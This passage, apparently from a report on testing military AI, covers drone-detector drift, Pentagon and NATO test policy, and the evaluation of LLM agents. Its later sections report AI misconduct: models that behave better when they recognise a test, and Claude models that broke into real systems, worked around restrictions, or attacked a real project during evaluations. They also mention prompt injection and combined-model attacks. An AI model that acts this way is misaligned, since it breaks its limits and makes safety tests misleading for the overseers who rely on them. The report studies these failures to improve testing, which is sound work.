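| Category | Test share | Field share | Field − test | ln(field ÷ test) | Product |
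|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
| No snow | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.251 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.270 |

The index is 0.27, just above 0.25, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for action. With 29 per cent snow it would be just under 0.25 and raise no alarm, though the detector would have almost the same difficulties. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the rule without considering how often it gives false alarms or misses real changes. Minitab's statistical software help page, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treats 0.2 as a severe difference.

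The choice of categories also matters. This two-category index doesn't change if fog settles over the dry ground, because foggy pictures still count as "no snow".

### Why an alert does not reveal accuracy

The detector from the earlier example finds 95 per cent of vehicles in desert and 60 per cent in snow. If the vehicles are split between desert and snow in the same proportions as the pictures, an increase from 10 to 30 per cent snow lowers its overall recall from 91.5 to 84.5 per cent. The recall of a detector that found 95 per cent in both places would not change, yet the index would be 0.27 for both detectors. Minitab therefore tells users to investigate separately how drift affects the model's performance.

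The armed pickups cause the opposite problem, because they can lower recall without changing the index. If they come to make up a fifth of the enemy's vehicles and the detector labels all of them civilian, recall falls from 91.5 to about 73 per cent, but the index stays at zero as long as the share of snow is unchanged.

To measure recall directly, analysts need true labels. A bank learns which borrowers repaid their loans, but a reconnaissance unit may never learn whether there were vehicles under the trees. Soldiers can estimate the detector's precision by checking the boxes it drew, perhaps from a lower altitude. To find the vehicles it missed, someone has to search pictures without boxes. Estimating a recall of about 90 per cent to within 5 points requires a sample of about 140 military vehicles. If one picture in 100 shows such a vehicle, an analyst must search 14,000 pictures, which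 takes about 19 hours at five seconds each. The analyst will also miss some well-camouflaged vehicles, so the estimate will probably be too high.

### Where the loop breaks

Jamming can keep the most useful pictures from reaching the analysts. Suppose it is heaviest over the snowy part of the front, so that every dry-ground picture gets through but only a third of the snow pictures do. The true share of snow is 30 per cent, but the analysts see 12.5 per cent, and their index is below 0.01. Drones that crash or are shot down cause a similar bias, because their recordings are often lost with them.

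Small samples cause both missed changes and false alarms. If the true share of snow is 30 per cent but the unit recovers only 50 pictures, the index passes 0.25 only when at least 15 of them show snow, so the unit misses the change about 45 per cent of the time. Using more categories makes the index noisier. With ten equally common categories and 50 pictures, it exceeds 0.25 about one time in four even when nothing has changed. If no field picture falls into a category, the index has no finite value because the formula requires the logarithm of zero.

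An enemy who knows that the Army retrains its detector on pictures from the front can place decoys there to corrupt the training data. If labellers mistake inflatable tanks for real ones, the next version will learn to identify inflatable tanks as real. The enemy could also set off monitoring alarms, hoping that the unit goes back to an older version whose weaknesses the enemy already knows from a captured drone. The monitoring software is also a target, and the Department of Defense's cybersecurity guide for AI has a separate table of threats to monitoring and ways to reduce them.

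Updates can also arrive faster than testers can check them. If the contractor delivers a version every week and a full retest takes three, the unit must choose between an untested detector and one that is three weeks old. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that rapid changes make it harder to generalize from any particular test. Automated tests on stored pictures can take minutes, but they can't show whether tired soldiers will cope with the boxes the new version draws. An agent that stores notes in memory can change even without an update.

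### Update cycles in Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine has an unusually large supply of data for this loop. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from the DELTA battle-management system. In September 2026, Britain became the first foreign government to get access to the platform. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage daily.

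Ukraine removes identifying details from the Avengers data and delays their release to protect soldiers. British companies must work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. These precautions are reasonable because footage can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. But the delay means that foreign developers train on older footage, which may predate the enemy's latest camouflage. Ukraine does not appear to have published how often it retrains its models or how well they perform after an update, so the size of the dataset is weak evidence of how quickly Ukraine turns new footage into updated models.

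The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines and other threats. According to ExecutiveBiz, five companies signed agreements in 2022 to build tools that modify, track and redeploy these models. One of them, Domino Data Lab, won a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* that the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send out corrections.

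Teaching the drones to recognise a new mine used to take up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days. Its chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz within a week. Defense and Munitions gives two weeks to deploy a model, down from six months, and two weeks to retrain one, down from 12. The figures may cover different parts of the process. They do not show how many mines an updated model finds, and it is unclear how much testing they include. Labels are also a problem, because the Navy can send a diver or another drone to inspect an object that the model flagged, but may not learn about a missed mine until a ship hits it.

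Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* makes a similar claim for Aegis, the Navy's shipborne combat system. The company says machine learning and automated testing have shortened a process from months to days or even hours. Automated tests are well suited to confirming that a radar still recognises older missiles, but they can include a new drone only after someone has recorded or simulated it.

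### The September 2026 software instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires the responsible part of the department to define measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability and monitor them continuously while the capability is in operation. The same part must also assess the risks of that particular use and verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory. Software must also have ways to recover from faults or roll back to an earlier state. Research and prototype software is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use.

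Under the instruction, developers are to treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates". Operational testers must accept validated automated test results and telemetry, the data a system sends about its own operation, as evidence if they are realistic enough. This could save much repeated work. Systems must still meet the benchmarks before fielding, and operational evaluations must still take place in realistic mission environments. AI may also write some of the updates. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions.

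The Department of War sets no retest interval in the instruction and doesn't say what must happen if a system falls below its benchmark in service. It also doesn't solve the shortage of labels. A program can monitor the detector's speed and average confidence continuously, but it can monitor recall only if someone keeps finding the vehicles the detector missed. Programs may be tempted to choose benchmarks that are easy to monitor.

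### Updating instead of testing

Some advocates of fast software development would let quick updates replace much of the testing before fielding. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, urged it to accept "70% solutions", meaning software that meets 70% of the requirements, within months and add functions in cycles of weeks. The board advised against requiring operational testers to certify software before deployment and recommended automated test environments instead.

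War provides some evidence for this view. No test range can reproduce an enemy who changes tactics every month, and the results of a two-year trial may be accurate only for conditions that no longer exist. In Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, Tsvok, Ukraine's defence AI chief, said of the country, "This is the place where you can understand whether your system works." But developers there also test away from the front. A photograph in Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) shows an operator with an AI drone at a test site in central Ukraine.

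The main objection to relying on updates after fielding is that the first failures happen in combat. Suppose an armed drone makes 50 attacks a week and has a fault that makes it hit a civilian vehicle once in every 100 attacks. The first mistake will come after about two weeks on average. If the Army recognises it at once but takes six months to correct the fault, it can expect about 13 more mistaken attacks. If the correction takes a week, the expected number falls to 0.5. Fast updating therefore prevents most of the later harm but not the first mistake. A realistic trial of 300 attacks before fielding would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

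The example also assumes that somebody notices the mistake. If the unit records a burnt-out farm truck as a destroyed military vehicle, no alert goes out, and the contractor may use the mislabeled picture to train the next version.

Soldiers can also die while a system is held back for a trial, so the amount of testing before fielding should depend on how much harm a failure would cause and how likely the unit is to notice it. An unarmed camera drone whose operator checks every object it marks can reasonably go to a unit early, with a warning about using it in snow. There is much less reason to rush an armed drone that chooses its own targets, or a mine detector whose missed mines go unnoticed until a ship sails over them.

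## Testing language models and agents

A tester who knows what was in a picture can mark a vehicle detector's answer right or wrong. A language model writes text in reply to whatever a user types. Testers need another way to decide which of its answers are acceptable, because two good summaries of the same intelligence report may not share a sentence, and the same model may write a different summary each time.

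The Department of Defense manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, until test procedures for it "mature". Language models must still be tested under the September 2026 software instruction, but their testers must work out the method themselves.

Testers of language models can't simply reuse the manual's four datasets, because the rules for those datasets assume that testers can inspect the training data and pick test examples that are not in it. A commercial language model has usually been trained on a large part of the public internet. A tester who asks it about a well-known battle can hardly rule out that the answer was in its training data.

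### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and a control loop so it can pursue a task over many steps. A chatbot might summarise a report that an officer pastes in, while an agent can search for the report, compare it with three others and draft a plan.

CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, European and Southern Commands, and the contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets, so, like Maven, they would probably not need senior review. The department promised "rigorous testing,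 operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but also "aggressive timelines". It did not specify in the announcement who would test the agents, how they would do so, or what standard the agents would have to meet.

Other parts of the department are building agents too. An intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that people had many opportunities to build their own, but that tracking how every agent performs was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The Pentagon test office works from a list of named programs, which is unlikely to include an agent that a staff officer builds in an afternoon.

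### Guidance that partly fills the gap

In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima within CDAO to study generative AI. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems, along with weak security and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It recommends putting test teams inside pilot projects and making CDAO and the Pentagon test office responsible for adopting new test methods as they appear.

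In December 2024, the month the manual took effect, CDAO also released a toolkit for people who run generative AI projects. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it has 33 tools that an earlier AI toolkit lacked and a guide for deciding whether generative AI suits a user's need. The toolkit helps a project team check its own work, but it isn't a procedure for independent testers.

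CDAO has also worked with outside organisations. In February 2024 it gave Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, a one-year contract to create a framework for testing language models. The company said this would include test sets for military tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024). In a later pilot, CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence examined three well-known language models in two military medical uses and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The findings are useful for deciding what to fix, but the count is not a failure rate, because it depends on how many people looked and for how long.

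Congress set deadlines for more formal assessment of AI in section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). It required the secretary to set up a team led by CDAO by 1 June 2026. The team must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures, by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Agent Network started almost a year before the framework was due.

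The law's definition of a major system also leaves gaps. To qualify, a system must affect an important information system, have at least 500 users in the department each year, and support military operations or other department functions. An agent that helps 40 officers plan a brigade's operations would have too few users to qualify, however serious its mistakes might be.

CDAO may also lack the people to do this work. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that the department reported 378 uses of AI at that time (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October). In November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office but did not change its mission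 (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

### An agent in a command post

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie existing test methods, and concluded that agents weaken all of them. They grouped the assumptions into four clusters: specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability. To identify them, they screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. About a dozen interviews with people in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy helped them interpret the documents.

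Suppose a brigade headquarters on the northern front uses an agent to help supply three forward battalions. Every few hours, the agent reads inventory reports, weather reports and drone images. One subagent finds routes and another works out what each battalion needs. The agent then proposes a convoy plan for an officer to approve. It keeps notes from one shift to the next.

An agent's testers need an assurance case, a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim about how the agent will behave in use. They might claim that the agent proposes workable plans, and cite a trial in which 190 of its 200 plans were workable. For the trial to support the claim, they have to argue that the agent in the field is the same system, doing the same job in similar conditions. Richard and colleagues consider this step the weak point.

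**Specifiability** means that testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections well enough to choose representative trials. Testers often sort cases into classes that they expect a system to handle alike, and try one from each. But the class "transfer ten trucks" might include both moving trucks between depots and taking trucks reserved for the wounded, where a mistake would have very different consequences. The number of possible sequences of actions also grows quickly. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 of them.

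The agent also chooses what to read. If it consults different sources in fog, testers comparing foggy and clear days cannot tell whether the fog or the different sources changed its plans. A file may contain text planted by an enemy that the model treats as an instruction, and checking the file's format will not catch this. If the brigade connects the agent to an ally's database in the third week, the trial results are still for an agent without that connection.

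**Stability** means that repeated trials give comparable results, that the results stay valid until someone changes the system, and that the system's objective stays the same. Two staffs who give the agent identical information may get different plans, because a small difference at an early step changes every later one. If the agent infers from a lack of traffic that a bridge is closed and writes this down, the officer on duty two days later may mistake the note for an observation. The agent's behaviour has changed, but its version number hasn't, so nothing prompts a retest. The agent might also start to put fuel ahead of ammunition, and the plan would look the same whether it had responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted.

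**Composability** means that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. The route subagent may assume that a bridge reopens on Tuesday, while the stock subagent assumes that no convoy can cross before Thursday. Each answer is reasonable, but the combined plan fails. In an experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe answers 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. Testers therefore cannot assume that a system is safe because each part passed. The figure does not predict how often an ordinary team of agents would fail, since the attacker chose that combination to do harm.

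**Supervisability** means that a person can understand the agent and has the authority and time to stop it. If the logistics officer approves 98 of 100 plans, either the plans are good or the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why. Testers could also insert ten bad plans during an exercise. The officer's review is a real safeguard if it catches nine of them, but not if it catches only two.

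### Narrower claims

The study sets out ten claims that an assurance case might include for the first three clusters. The examples below apply the study's suggested methods to the supply agent.

| Cluster | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent works within a defined role and range of conditions | Trials across stated ranges of weather, roads and stocks |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise a bad process behind a good-looking plan | Review of every step and tool the agent used |
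| Specifiability | Software checks critical actions before they happen | Attempts to send a convoy order without approval |
| Stability | Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Many runs of one task, starting with identical notes |
| Stability | They can trace a change to its cause | Replays with one note altered |
| Stability | Corrections reach everything that depends on them | A timed test that reports a bridge destroyed and checks every affected plan |
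| Composability | Testers have measured how the whole differs from its parts | Trials with all the agents connected |
| Composability | Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Slightly altered messages, to see what changes |
| Composability | They can trace a failure to its origin | A deliberate error in the stock count, followed through the system |
| Composability | They can detect unexpected joint behaviour | Long trials that track how the agents work together |

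Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable in a command post". They think narrower claims could hold once the methods mature. Testers might show that the agent works within a limited role, that both its steps and its final answers are acceptable, that software enforces certain rules, or that results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount.

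The claim about enforced rules is probably the easiest to support. A small conventional program can block any convoy order that lacks an officer's approval, and testers can check that program without predicting every plan the agent might produce. But the rule doesn't ensure that the plan is good, and a program can't enforce an instruction as vague as "keep the battalions supplied."

Checking the agent's steps is harder, because 200 runs of 20 steps produce 4,000 steps to review. Testers can have another language model mark them, but it may also be wrong. In the first benchmark to compare such model judges with experts, no judge did well on every kind of task. When other researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these judges to explore results and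 decide which runs people should examine, not to certify a system.

Some evidence can come only from use, as when testers monitor a fielded detector. The study suggests keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, with its original notes, and giving it a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs. If the two copies start to propose different plans, changes in the fielded agent's notes may have altered its behaviour. The testers would still have to find out which copy was right. The study also suggests giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

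The study did not run any of these tests on a military agent. It inferred where methods fail from descriptions of the methods and of agents, so a practice that looks unsound on paper might still catch most serious faults. Classified programs may have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers often do things that no manual records. The researchers chose interviewees through personal contacts, and many of the methods they recommend come from papers and have not been tried in a command post. They did not assess ways to test supervisability, which would require experiments with human operators. The study gives good reasons to question the argument in an agent's assurance case, but a commander cannot use it to estimate how often the supply agent will fail.

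### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets most single steps right can still have a much lower success rate on whole tasks. If the supply agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 20-step plan without an error is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. For a 100-step plan, the chance is about 37 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of 20-step plans without an error, the agent would need to get 99.95 per cent of steps right, or make about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

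In practice, errors at different steps often share a cause, so an agent may complete more or fewer plans than it would if the errors were independent. Suppose the agent never errs when its map is current, but gets one step in ten wrong when the map is out of date, which happens on one task in ten. Its average reliability per step is still 99 per cent. It completes about 91 per cent of plans without an error, compared with 82 per cent if errors were independent, but only 12 per cent when the map is out of date. If the enemy has just destroyed several bridges, every map is out of date and the 12 per cent rate applies to all plans.

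Later steps may also be harder, because the agent is working from its own accumulating notes. If its reliability is 99 per cent at each of the first ten steps and 95 per cent at each of the next ten, it will complete about 54 per cent of plans without an error. Testers who gave it fresh, correct information at every step would miss this drop in reliability. One early mistake can also cause many more. If the agent misreads a stock return at step three, it may follow the right procedure at every remaining step but use the wrong figures, and so send the wrong supplies.

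Checking each step makes a correct plan more likely. If the agent or an officer catches and corrects four out of five errors before they affect the next step, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and about 96 per cent of plans are correct. A second copy of the same model may catch far fewer errors, because it tends to misread the same things.

The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 82 per cent, so testers should measure whole tasks instead of multiplying scores for single steps. They need about 230 independent runs to estimate a success rate near 82 per cent to within 5 points. If the agent keeps its notes from one run to the next, the runs are not independent. Richard and colleagues warn that such linked errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

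### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a vehicle detector, which processes a picture the same way on a test range and in a war, a language model can respond to signs that it is in a test, such as invented names, tidy data or a suspiciously convenient chance to break a rule. If it follows rules more carefully when those signs are present, it will look safer in the test than it is in the field. It may also mistake a real situation for a simulation and act as though its actions have no consequences.

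Suppose testers give the supply agent 100 chances to send an order without approval. The agent classifies 80 of these situations as tests and sends an unapproved order in one of them. It classifies the other 20 as real and sends an unapproved order in five. The testers report a rate of 6 per cent, but a unit should expect about 25 per cent if the agent classifies every situation there as real. Reweighting could correct the figure, as it did for snow and desert, if the testers knew which situations the agent had classified as tests. But they can't identify those situations as reliably as they can identify snow in a picture.

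Incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm outside a laboratory when it mistakes a real environment for a test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Richard and colleagues see the July disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI as signs that testing of advanced models is still largely improvised.

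A case at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. During a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, a Claude model acted against a real software project. The institute found that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. It may not have believed the message, since a tester could easily write one, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. An army would need to know which, because clearer labels would help only if the model believed them.

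Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's tests, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone cannot show whether the models have become safer or merely better at recognising tests.

Testers can label the same situation as an exercise in some runs and as real in others. Suppose the supply agent breaks a rule in 4 of 200 runs with the exercise label and 16 of 200 with the real label. That difference would be too large to attribute to chance and would show that exercise results understate the problem. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agent might ignore both labels. Testers can also replay real events from a unit's records, which contain the gaps and contradictions that invented scenarios often lack.

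It's difficult to make a test both realistic and safe. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A sealed test protects outsiders, but it is less like actual use and may be easier for a model to recognise. An army has the same difficulty in testing an agent that can send orders over its command network.

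Military headquarters also rehearse often, sometimes on the systems they would use in war. After six months of exercises, an agent may have hundreds of notes in its memory about simulated attacks. When a real attack begins, it could treat the first reports as part of another exercise. Testers could check for this by giving the agent a realistic alert after a long series of rehearsals, but they would miss the problem if the agent started the trial with an empty memory.

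### Models on classified networks

A company that sells a language model to the military tests the general version first. The military may then install it on a classified network, add secret documents, connect it to its own tools and give it to users whose questions the company is not allowed to see. The company may not see how the military uses the model, and the military usually knows less about how the company trained it.

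Suppose the developer finds that its model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly when it has the right document. The military then adds a search tool that finds the right document 80 per cent of the time. Unless the model can answer without the document, the combined system will be right about 76 per cent of the time. The military would be wrong to rely on the 95 per cent figure, and the developer could not have measured the lower one without access to the secret documents.

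The Pentagon plans to use commercial models widely. According to Air University, Hegseth said in January 2026 that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. The department's GenAI.mil portal began with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

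Tools on the portal are certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. This security approval does not measure whether the answers are right. CDAO also says Gemini checks its output against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations. A classified network is normally cut off from the public internet, so a version installed there would presumably lose that check, and its users might see more hallucinations than the developer's tests suggested.

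Several laws and policies bear on who should test the installed version. For intelligence agencies, section 6603 of the 2026 defence act covers publicly available models in classified environments. It requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards and ensure there are secure places to evaluate the models, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Another section requires agency heads to track the performance of the AI they buy or build, including its safety and lawfulness, according to Tech Policy Press.

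Responsibility is more spread out inside the Pentagon. Section 1533 directs CDAO to issue guidance on commercial models, and the framework due in 2027 must include a way for the department to use assessments by other federal agencies. Those assessments could save work on the general model, but they would not cover the Army's documents or tools. According to GAO, CDAO currently sets responsible-AI policy, while the services and defence agencies carry it out and find the staff. The service or agency that installs a model would therefore normally have to test the finished system. It would also have to test again after a major update. The White House memorandum of June 2026 should at least ensure that the government knows about such updates.

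The developer can still help without seeing any secrets, by supplying test questions and marking software for the military to run on its own network. The military could then send back scores or an unclassified description of each failure. Even these reports may reveal something sensitive, because a list of topics on which a model fails shows what its users ask about.

Some members of Congress want more reporting on military AI. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary of defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A House Armed Services Committee draft includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such reports would help engineers find faults, but engineers could not use them to rank models by safety unless the reports also recorded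 how much people used each model. Lin and colleagues make this point about reports of self-driving car crashes. If one model has 20 reported incidents in a million uses and another has five in 10,000, the second has fewer reports but 25 times the rate of reported incidents.

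## NATO's principles and the procedures of other militaries

Like the Pentagon, other militaries have to decide who defines a system's operating envelope, who tests it, who approves it, and what happens when the system or its surroundings change in service. NATO has agreed on principles for military AI but leaves most of these decisions to its 32 members. One member, Britain, has published a directive with 209 numbered paragraphs that covers all four.

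### NATO's six principles

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed itself and its members to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying. The last column gives one way testers might apply each principle to the reconnaissance drone.

| Principle | Commitment | Possible check on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI complies with national and international law | Lawyers review how units will use its reports |
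| Responsibility and accountability | People use appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility applies | Every model version has a named person who accepted it |
| Explainability and traceability | People can understand and review the system well enough for their role | Analysts can trace a wrong box to a model version and its data |
| Reliability | AI has well-defined uses, and testing within those uses covers its whole life cycle | Testers try every condition that the stated use includes |
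| Governability | People can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off | Testers time how long soldiers take to notice a fault |
| Bias mitigation | Developers take active steps to reduce unintended bias | Testers check whether one region's farm trucks cause more false alarms than another's |

The reliability principle requires testing only within a system's stated uses, so the wording of those uses determines what must be tested. If a drone's stated use is "find military vehicles", it covers every season and climate, which no affordable test could do. A narrower use, such as "find military vehicles on dry, open ground in daylight", can be tested, but a unit that takes the drone into snow is then outside the stated use, and the principle doesn't set out what the drone must do there. A project team that wants its system to pass the tests also has a reason to choose the narrower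 wording.

Governability covers part of that gap, since members must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Turning off the detector's boxes takes a second, but a soldier may need much longer to realise that they have become unreliable. If the detector started missing vehicles at dusk and the soldier noticed 40 minutes later, the unit would have sent bad reports in the meantime, yet the drone would still pass a test of the off switch alone. Testers would have to introduce faults without warning and time the crew's response. They would also have to check what the unit can do without the system. A drone crew can watch plain video instead, but a missile-defence battery that turns off its software during an attack may have no workable alternative.

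None of the principles includes a number or a test method. NATO expected its AI test centres to develop best practices for members later.

### Test centres and certification

In 2021 NATO planned to use national test centres linked to DIANA, its accelerator for new defence technology. Its revised strategy of July 2024 is more ambitious and aims for the main parts of an Alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI, again using DIANA's network. Allied facilities can try an AI application under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions, and should be able to determine whether forces can use it safely and in line with the six principles.

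As Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports, the new text on testing is much more detailed and directive than the brief suggestions of 2021. But NATO also acknowledged in the revised strategy that it needed to learn more about which test services, skilled testers and certification bodies its members had, and it planned to use that knowledge to recommend good practice. It was therefore still some way from running common tests.

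NATO gave the work on certification to its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each NATO member nominates one expert to the board, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society, and from fields as different as engineering and philosophy. The board is a forum for sharing practice and writing guidance, and does not test systems itself.

Under NATO's terms for the board, its certification standard will be a process standard, which will set requirements for how a team works, not for how well its product performs. Two contractors could both meet the standard by documenting their data, assessing the risks and reviewing their results, even if one's detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles in snow and the other's finds 60 per cent. A commander therefore could not rely on the certificate as evidence that a drone works in winter. The certificate would still help a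 buyer see how each contractor arrived at its figure, and a single performance standard would be hard to write for products as different as a vehicle detector and a maintenance scheduler.

NATO's own bodies must follow the certification standard once the board issues it, but member states can choose whether to use it. The board must avoid creating unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption. The people who run AI projects for NATO's bodies will periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Self-assessment takes few resources and makes a team think about the right questions, but a team that overlooked snow in its test plan will probably overlook it in its self-assessment too.

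The standard has taken longer than planned. The board started work on it on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). Britain's directive still described it as under development in November 2024, and NATO does not appear to have published a finished version since. In a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid notes that NATO has also yet to develop an overarching standard for monitoring whether members put bias mitigation into practice.

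On 6 August 2025, NATO (2025) approved the public version of a Data Quality Framework. Members can combine their pictures and labels more easily if they describe them in the same way, and the revised strategy treats good data as a prerequisite for reliable AI. In a handbook, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited centre of expertise, advises armed forces to evaluate models with meaningful operational metrics and to monitor them after deployment. Neither the framework nor the handbook commits members to a particular test.

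NATO has come closer to a shared test result with a badge for products that companies have tried on its "innovation ranges". UK Defence Journal's *The NATO Innovation Badge* explains that a country could decide to buy a badged product without evaluating it from scratch. NATO sees the badge as one of the main ways to adopt new products within 24 months. The ranges are mainly for newer companies, because large defence firms already have access to national facilities. Ukrainian companies have taken part in tests at the Sēlija range in Latvia.

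The badge is not specific to AI, and for learned software the place and season of the trial matter a great deal. Suppose a company tests the drone's detector in Latvia in winter, with 80 per cent of the vehicles in snow. The detector finds 67 per cent of them, and the product might not get a badge. A southern European army that would fly the drone only over dry ground could expect it to find 95 per cent, so it would lose a useful system if the badge were refused. If the company tested in a dry August, the product might earn its badge easily, and an army in northern Norway would be misled about how well the detector works in snow. Reporting results for each condition would let both armies judge how well the detector would work where they operate.

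In a text dated 8 July 2026, NATO (2026) said that members would do more to help new suppliers through existing regulatory frameworks and certification and accreditation pathways. The word "existing" suggests that a small company selling to ten members may still have to satisfy several national authorities, even if it has a badge.

### One system in several armies

Because NATO relies on its members to test, a system that several of them use may have been tested by several members or by only one. Members could estimate failure rates more precisely by combining their results. If three members each run 100 trials of the same detector, and it never mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle, each can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. With all 300 trials, they can claim at the same confidence level that it is below about 1 per cent.

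The combined claim holds only if all three tested the same version in conditions like those where they will use it, and reported every failure. Reporting every failure may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a country that discovers a paint pattern can defeat the detector has good reason to tell as few people as possible. If it leaves those trials out of the shared results, its allies will think the detector is safer than it is.

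Shared evidence also goes out of date when members update their systems separately. Suppose five countries buy the drone, and each retrains the detector on pictures from its own part of the front. If the drones exchange reports, testers now have five different detectors and 10 pairs of versions to check. Each time one country updates its version, four of those pairs have to be checked again. If all five countries update monthly, on different days, that makes 240 pair checks a year. The countries could agree on a common version and update it together, but an army that needs a correction for a new decoy this week will not want to wait for four others.

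Members also differ in how much they can test. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes European members' adoption of military AI as uneven and US dominance as a serious issue for the alliance. It argues that Europeans need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States. A small army that buys an American system will probably depend on American test evidence too, at least at first. The cuts to the Pentagon test office therefore also matter to allies that buy American systems.

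### How Britain defines an envelope

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is binding on everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It covers software that recognises objects in reconnaissance pictures. It also covers generative AI and reinforcement learning, which the American manual on operational testing does not. It excludes low-risk office tools and predictive text on phones.

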